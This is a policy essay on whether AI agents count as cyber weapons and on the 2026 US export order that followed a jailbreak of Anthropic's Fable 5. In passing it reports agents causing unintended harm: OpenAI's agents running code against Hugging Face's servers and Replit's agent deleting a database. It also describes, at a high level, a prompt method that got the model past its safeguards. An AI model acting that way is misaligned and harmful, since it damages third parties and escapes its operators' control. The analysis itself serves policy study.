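Scholars defined cyber weapons before capable agents existed. A narrow definition discussed in Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Cyber weapons definition* covers only destructive software with "no other possible uses". That excludes every general-purpose agent and any attack tool that a security tester could also use. Thomas Rid's broader definition, quoted in a document at the National Security Archive, covers code used, or designed to be used, to threaten or cause harm. An agent would meet this definition during an attack but not during ordinary office work.

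*Cyber-Weapons* (Rid and McBurney, 2012) places malicious code on a spectrum from generic tools with little potential for damage to specific weapons with a lot. Rid and McBurney expect the most destructive code to take more time and intelligence gathering to develop and to work against fewer targets. Claude Mythos Preview fits this pattern poorly because it is a general model that found serious flaws in every major operating system. The pattern may still hold for attacks that require knowledge of a particular site, such as one that causes a long blackout.

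Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, wrote a definition specifically for AI. They object to US policies that judge a model's danger by the computing power used to train it, since a small specialised model can be dangerous and a large general one harmless. Their definition of AI weaponisation has five parts:

| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| "Intentional employment" | Deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist group's, but not a scientist's legitimate study of poisons |
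| "Objective immediate capability" | What the system can already do, whatever its developer intended |
| Physical, digital or psychological harm | Violence; destroyed data or disabled infrastructure; propaganda or fakes on a scale meant to incite violence or disrupt civic life |
| "Decisive asymmetric advantage" in conflict | Abilities that could change the outcome of a war, beyond ordinary gains in efficiency |
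| To "materially facilitate" such effects | Savings in the skill, time or resources that an attacker needs |

An AI system qualifies if either of the first two parts applies together with any of the other three, so capability can be enough without intent. A system counts as helping an attacker only if the harmful effect is immediate or needs no more than "trivial modification". A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets therefore does not qualify.

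### Does capability alone make an agent a weapon?

The most capable models count as weapons under this definition. Gupta and Reddie say that a system able to produce attacks on previously unknown software flaws is a weaponised capability "by virtue of its performance". Mythos Preview could do this, so it would qualify whether Mozilla or a criminal gang used it. Yet in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, stresses that it is not a specialised hacking model. If hacking skill keeps growing along with general programming skill, more ordinary coding agents will meet the definition.

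Gupta and Reddie say their definition can exclude a large model that people use for harmless purposes if there is no credible way to misuse it. The exception doesn't cover a model that is good at hacking, because there are obviously credible ways to misuse it. They also write that an AI model can become a weapon when someone intentionally develops, modifies or deploys it for military effects. This fits poorly with a clause that makes intent unnecessary.

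Whether a weaker agent counts as weaponised depends on how much help is "material". An agent that writes persuasive messages could save a propagandist time, but a word processor could too. Gupta and Reddie want independent tests to settle such questions by measuring, for example, how quickly and how often a model produces working attacks. They do not set a threshold, so two people could agree on every test result for an office agent and still disagree about whether it is weaponised.

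Safeguards complicate the answer further, because removing them from a downloaded model might count as a trivial modification. The same weights could then meet the definition when users can download them but not when a company hosts them. That makes sense if the aim is to judge what users can do, but it means "weaponised" describes how a company releases a model as much as the model itself.

Gupta and Reddie base their approach on the law of armed conflict, which supports their view that code can be a weapon and that its effects matter more than its physical form. The law gives less support to the capability clause. An Article 36 review covers normal or expected use, whereas the clause can classify a system as a weapon because of a use that its developer forbids and most users never attempt.

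### Three cases

Whether "weapon" is an accurate word depends heavily on the definition, as three examples show: a general office agent, a criminal group's version of the same agent, and a small military vision model.

| | Office agent | Same model set up for intrusion | Small model for finding parts of warships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to harm? | No | The set-up is, the model is not | Probably, but its makers' purpose is unknown |
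| Able to cause serious harm? | Depends on the model and its permissions | Yes, if it is skilled enough | Weak in tests |
| In harmful use? | No | Yes | No known use |
| Law of armed conflict | Not a weapon in ordinary office use | Usually outside it, because this is crime rather than war | A weapon component or a means of warfare if a military adopts it for targeting |
| Gupta and Reddie's definition | Weaponised if the model can already produce serious attacks | Weaponised through deliberate use | Doubtful at its tested performance |
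| Reason to control its spread? | Only if the model adds serious risk | Yes, for the attack tools and stolen access | Yes, if it adds to what a military can do |

The criminal's use of Claude Code for extortion is a real example of the middle case. "Weapon" is a fair description of the agent combined with the criminal's goal and false instructions, but not of Claude Code when a programmer uses it to fix a website. Banning the criminal's account stops that use without taking the model away from anyone else.

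The vision model was trained on a dataset called Zhousidun, the Chinese name for the American Aegis combat system. In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) report finding it on a public website. The dataset contains 608 images of American and allied warships, with boxes drawn around their radars and missile launchers. Most ship-detection research is about finding whole vessels, so labels on these parts suggest an interest in targeting.

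Gupta and colleagues trained a widely used vision model on the images. It scored 0.926 out of 1 on the dataset's test pictures, but 0.45 on computer-generated views of a destroyer at sea. In those views, it found 26% of the parts, although 87% of its detections were correct. From satellite-like angles, it found 18%. The team thinks a military would be unlikely to use a model this weak, but that a small set of real images and further training could make it powerful.

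The dataset's origin is equally uncertain. It probably came from ShanghaiTech University, but its creator could have been an academic, a naval scientist or a student hoping to impress employers. Gupta and Reddie later described it more firmly, as created for a model designed to identify and target parts of warships. The tested model might not meet their own definition, however, because collecting real images of these ships is not trivial. Their other, stronger example is Ukraine's military, which is using modest hardware to run models about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest language models.

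### Agents and other controlled technologies

Comparisons with weapons often depend on properties that agents do not have.

| | Main purpose | Physical bottleneck | Ease of copying | Civilian value | Recall after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Energy, medicine or bombs | Strong, because enrichment is difficult | Nobody can copy it | High, but few organisations need to hold it | Difficult, but authorities can count and seize it |
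| Pathogens | None in nature; research in laboratories | Samples, equipment and practical skill | They multiply in suitable conditions | Research and vaccines | Not possible after an outbreak, though containment may work |
| Commercial spyware | Secret access to people's devices | Weak | Easy if the code leaks | Narrow, mainly police investigations | The seller can cut off hosted customers, but not leaked copies |
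| Encryption software | Protecting information | Almost none | Very easy | Very high | Not possible for public copies |
| Autonomous agents | General work | Large computers for training, fewer for use | Easy for open weights, theft needed for closed ones | Very high and broad | Possible for hosted agents, not for downloaded ones |

Nuclear material is the poorest match for an agent. Someone can copy a model and leave the original intact, which is impossible with enriched uranium. Buchanan expected the large amount of computing power behind Mythos Preview to limit who could build something similar for a while, but a downloadable model matched its hacking skill in about seven months.

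*The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) compares advanced AI with the internet and the radio spectrum, which have military effects only when people connect them to equipment or infrastructure. People also compared earlier technologies of this kind to nuclear weapons, and scholars later judged those comparisons misleading. The paper is about a future AI with human-level general ability, but the point about connection also applies to present-day agents, which need a connected pipeline or drone to do physical damage. Agents can still cause harm without physical damage, for example by stealing medical records.

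AI agents resemble pathogens more in their danger than in their everyday use. A laboratory may keep a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine, so the Biological Weapons Convention's restrictions on biological agents depend on their type, quantity and purpose. But ordinary people have no reason to keep such a virus at home, while millions have a good reason to use an AI agent.

Agents have most in common with encryption software, which is also easy to copy and useful to almost everyone. Controls on encryption sometimes had odd results. For example, an older text of the US *Code of Federal Regulations* exempted source code in a printed book but controlled the same code on a disk. Unlike encryption, which can hide a criminal's messages, an agent can carry out much of a break-in. In that respect, an agent set up for intrusion is closer to spyware, although a general agent isn't built for secret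 access as spyware is.

### Severity and an adversary

The best reason to use the word "weapon" is that it makes people consider both severe harm and a hostile person. If an agent has a fault that appears once in a million ordinary tasks, an honest user will probably never see it, but an attacker who learns what triggers it can trigger it every time. A developer who treats the fault as a normal product defect may accept the one-in-a-million rate and leave it for attackers to exploit.

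Boulanin and colleagues also give reasons to treat AI differently from a pick-up truck. AI lets less skilled people carry out some sophisticated attacks, lets attackers work on a much larger scale, and may introduce new kinds of harm. A word like "tool" covers all of these effects but doesn't convey that any of them is serious.

### Civilian value and unintended harm

The best reason not to call an agent a weapon is that the word treats one possible use as if it defined the agent. A missile's whole purpose is to destroy a target, whereas people use Muse mostly for errands such as shopping. Even the offensive skill has civilian value, because Mozilla needed a model that was good at finding flaws in order to repair them.

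Calling an agent a "weapon" also focuses attention on whoever is using it. But nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and the company running them was entitled to use them. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish misuse from accidents and from wider effects on society, and "weapon" fits only misuse well. Guns also go off by accident, but an owner can lock a gun away until it is needed. Replit's agent deleted a database while doing the job its user wanted, and locking the agent away would have meant giving up that work.

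*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) makes a related complaint that military debates tend to discuss AI in general and pay little attention to the differences between systems. "AI agents are weapons" has the same fault, since it covers both a shopping assistant and an extortionist's intrusion set-up. "Weapon" is accurate for the extortionist's set-up and for a targeting system that an army has deployed, but not for the shopping assistant. If a general model can break into well-protected software, describing that ability plainly is more informative than calling the model a "weapon" or "dual-use", a term that applies equally to the software in a self-driving car.

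## What the language of weapons does to policy

A misleading word can still lead to a good decision, for example by making a slow government act in time. The best test of this so far came in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, defended the order by saying that a way around one model's safeguards allowed "operability of a cyber weapon".

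### The order of 12 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary programme for showing new models to the government and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a few Project Glasswing partners. Accounts conflict on whether the government had objected to the release beforehand. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said officials knew of the plan and did not object, whereas Lawfare cites an official who said the administration had asked for a delay and Anthropic had declined.

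On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable past its safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration that night or the next morning. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not heard about a national security threat before then.

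The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Sacks wrote the next day that the government had acted reluctantly. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his view that a company that had lobbied for regulators to treat Mythos as a cyber weapon could hardly call the bypass minor. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic added that recalling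 models over such findings across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

Later tests favoured Anthropic on the narrow technical point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon's method made Fable identify several flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. But every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, also thought the prompts supported defensive work. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the order kept almost nothing from attackers that they could not get elsewhere, at least for this bypass.

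On 26 June the government let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the following day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

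### Export law applied to a conversation

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, making its legal basis public. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The firm finds no precedent for using the second provision against all foreigners worldwide.

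The harder legal problem is whether a foreigner who sends Fable a request and gets an answer has received an export. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but Fable's users never see its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares them to users of ordinary cloud software, which the Commerce Department has long treated as a service outside these rules. In January, the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

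The government's best argument is that foreign rivals could use Fable's responses for distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that this is enough. People can also, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as releasing the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic before the letter became public. He thought some responses, such as ones that help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. That theory would support blocking those responses, but a ban on the whole model needs evidence that Anthropic's filters do not work. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

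### What the government has not disclosed

The letter gave no details of the threat and did not identify which military intelligence uses the models would serve. Semafor, citing one person, reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House did not raise this suspicion when the two discussed the jailbreak. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that the government did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic when other companies' models might have similar weaknesses.

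The rules that followed are secret too. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for reviewing new models in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). By mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release the framework.

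Companies have nevertheless changed their behaviour. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials approved in July. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the threat of another export order makes the programme voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion.

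Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out a grudge as the motive for the export order. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military use of its models, and on 27 August a federal judge ruled that this was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). Sacks denies that the export order was connected to the dispute. The ruling does not prove him wrong, but a published standard would have let outsiders check whether the government had treated Anthropic the same way as its rivals.

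### Encryption and intrusion software

Governments have twice tried to control general-purpose code as if it were a weapon or close to one. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export only programs with short, 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values, while Americans could use 128-bit keys. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's browser in eight days by trying possible keys on borrowed computers.

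Strong encryption spread abroad anyway. Phil Zimmermann released his free program PGP in 1991, and it soon reached other countries over the internet. Supporters later exported the source code as printed books and scanned it back into computers. The government dropped most of its controls in 2000. The controls had probably kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for several years, which may have helped American intelligence agencies, though the evidence for that is mostly secret. They were still weakening security in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could make many websites fall back on the old export-grade encryption, which their servers still supported.

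The second attempt had a narrower aim, mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. It was made through the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 the member states added systems for creating, delivering or controlling intrusion software to the list of controlled goods. When the United States proposed its own version in 2015, security researchers objected that they would need a licence to discuss a software flaw with a foreign colleague. The member states added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks in 2017, and the American rule took effect only in 2022.

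Spyware spread in the meantime. Israel, home of the company that makes the Pegasus spyware, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, although it applies similar controls. In 2015 someone stole and published the code of the Italian spyware company Hacking Team, and criminals were using some of its attack methods within days. Italy withdrew the company's general export licence the following year, which could restrict its sales, but the code was already public. Still, a licence lets officials stop a known company from selling to a known abuser, which is a clearer target than encryption controls ever had.

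Officials could control a hosted agent in much the same way, but a downloaded model is more like PGP. Both histories also show that a broad rule can easily restrict defenders too. In June 2026, more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order on Fable and Mythos, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

### Regulating what is easy to count

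Loose talk of weapons can also lead governments to regulate the wrong thing. Gupta and Reddie trace how this happened with computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order warned about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but set its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. Export rules issued in 2022 had set limits on chip performance, and a framework issued in January 2025 used computing power to decide which models needed a licence. Officials had not said which abilities would make a model a weapon, so they regulated computing power, which they could measure.

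In Gupta and Reddie's account, this made the policy easy to abandon. The rules had never specified the danger, so nobody had to show that it had passed. The Trump administration announced the end of the 2025 framework within four months, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 it allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

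A fixed threshold also misses more capable models as training methods improve. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of skill halves each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, an eighth of the threshold, and the rule would no longer cover a model with the same abilities.

Gupta and Reddie propose setting thresholds by testing what models can do. CAISI would design the tests, a secure government computing facility would run them, and the results would determine which hardware and software needed controls. Regulators would have to update the tests constantly and could run them only once a model existed. Computing power is a cruder measure, but officials can estimate it before training begins, so it is useful for deciding whom to watch.

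The June order suggests that Gupta and Reddie are only partly right about the cause of the instability. It responded to something a model had done and made no reference to computing power, yet it lasted just 18 days. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that CAISI already tests leading models, but that no published standard connects a test result to a restriction. Changing what officials measure will not make policy stable unless they also say in advance what result would trigger action.

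### Weapons, hazardous products and general-purpose tools

If governments treat an agent as a weapon, they will tend to license it and deny it to enemies. If they treat it as a hazardous product, they will want tests before sale and compensation for people it injures. If they treat it as a general-purpose tool, they will punish people who misuse it and help everyone else withstand the damage. These categories overlap, since medicines are products that also need approval before sale. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, proposed a similar system for AI.

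Most current measures treat agents as hazardous products. This is how the main ones stood in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | What it does | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | Lifted on 30 June | Required a licence for foreign access | Weapon |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress, not law | Would require approval before the release of an advanced model | Weapon, or a medicine |
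| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions against outsiders | Product |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Will require published safety plans and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Product |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Requires published safety plans, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports within 15 days | Product |
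| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed on 16 November | Alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards | Product |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2026 | Let the European Commission test models, restrict their sale and fine their providers | Product |

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the two federal proposals, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) covers both state laws. The Los Angeles Times reported on the lawsuit, and The Next Web on the European powers. Nothing in the table mainly treats agents as tools. The closest equivalents are the ordinary laws against fraud and computer intrusion, and the clearinghouse that Trump's June executive order set up for sharing information about software flaws.

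Each framing has a different weakness:

| | Weapon | Hazardous product | General-purpose tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the harm? | Hostile use, but not accidents | Accidents and weak safeguards | Particular crimes, but an accident may involve no crime |
| Does it reach someone who can prevent the harm? | The developer, before release | The developer, the host and perhaps the seller | The criminal, and the owners of likely targets |
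| Does it cover open-weight models? | Before publication, in countries that apply the rule | Before publication, and afterwards through companies that host or sell them | Yes, at any time |
| Can a government enforce it? | Against companies in its own country | Against companies with assets or customers there | Poorly against anonymous or foreign attackers |

#### Naming the harm

Treating AI as a product works best for unintended harm. The Hugging Face attack involved no enemy to whom a licence could have denied access, but a court can still ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The SAFE AI Act draft addresses this kind of harm most specifically, because it would cover a model's unintended actions against third parties.

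The attack also exposes a gap in any rule that takes effect only at release. OpenAI was testing its agents internally, so a law requiring approval before release would not have affected them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use only internally. The draft SAFE AI Act proposes placing evaluators inside companies, where they could see such models. Europe's position is less clear. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, but some lawyers think a research exemption puts tests like these outside the law.

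#### Reaching open-weight models

Open-weight models are difficult for all three framings, especially licensing. A government can stop a domestic company from publishing weights if its courts allow it. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings have left the US federal government little room to do this. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections in case they do.

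Even a lawful American ban would not stop Moonshot from publishing in China. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help if they apply at the right chokepoints. Computing power is one candidate, since few people can run the largest downloadable models on their own machines.

Product law can apply to companies that rent out a foreign model, but New York's Act leaves out many developers because it covers only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is another easily counted proxy, and a small company could publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 without having to publish a safety plan in New York. Treating the model as a tool avoids these gaps, because a law against extortion applies whichever model the criminal used. But such a law usually takes effect only after somebody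 has been hurt, so this approach depends heavily on the resilience that governments have been slow to fund.

#### Enforcement

Penalties vary widely. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the Act covers. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million, which is a serious reason to take care. Neither penalty would deter a developer with no customers or assets in the place that imposed it.

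Incident reports help with the next attack more than the current one. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents about two days after they began running code on its servers, less than the 72 hours New York allows for filing a report. But a prompt report could have warned other organizations that testing agents in this way was dangerous, perhaps including the British institute whose test went wrong later that month.

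### The case for treating some agents as weapons

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents the government's case that export controls have always covered software and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to control. Hoefer adds that judging a model by its marginal risk is more precise than acting whenever a sensitive capability is present, but that the second approach may be wiser when nobody can take a capability back after it has spread.

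Supporters of the weapons framing can also point out that the alternatives are slow or inadequate. Most of the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after becoming law, whereas a downloadable model matched Mythos 5 at hacking in just under five months. Liability works poorly for catastrophes because a bankrupt company cannot compensate the victims of a pandemic. Supporters can add that the weapons framing has led to quick action. An administration that had promised to leave AI developers alone took two models off the market within about a day of Amazon's call, and Anthropic had a stronger filter less than three weeks later.

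These are good reasons for an emergency power, but they fit the June order badly. Anthropic could withdraw Fable at any time, and did so within hours, so the danger of an irreversible release was much smaller than with downloadable weights. Distillation is the exception, and the White House later accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. But a rule based on nationality would not reliably stop a distiller who bought access through an American reseller. The irreversibility argument applies best to publishing weights, which export controls have not so far covered. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that even the Biden-era control on model weights did not cover open ones.

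The order also harmed security. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, about a tenth of the time before a downloadable model caught up, although they could still use Anthropic's other models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also worry that a developer that finds a dangerous biological ability in its next model will hesitate to tell a government that might respond with a ban. The government would then lose time it needs to prepare.

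Several of the order's critics still want the government to be able to stop a release. Amodei had called for such a power days before the letter arrived, provided it relied on outside assessment and included protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for jailbreaks, which could supply part of the missing standard. It scores how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score close to zero on the first measure. Officials could have checked this before the order by giving the same prompts to other models.
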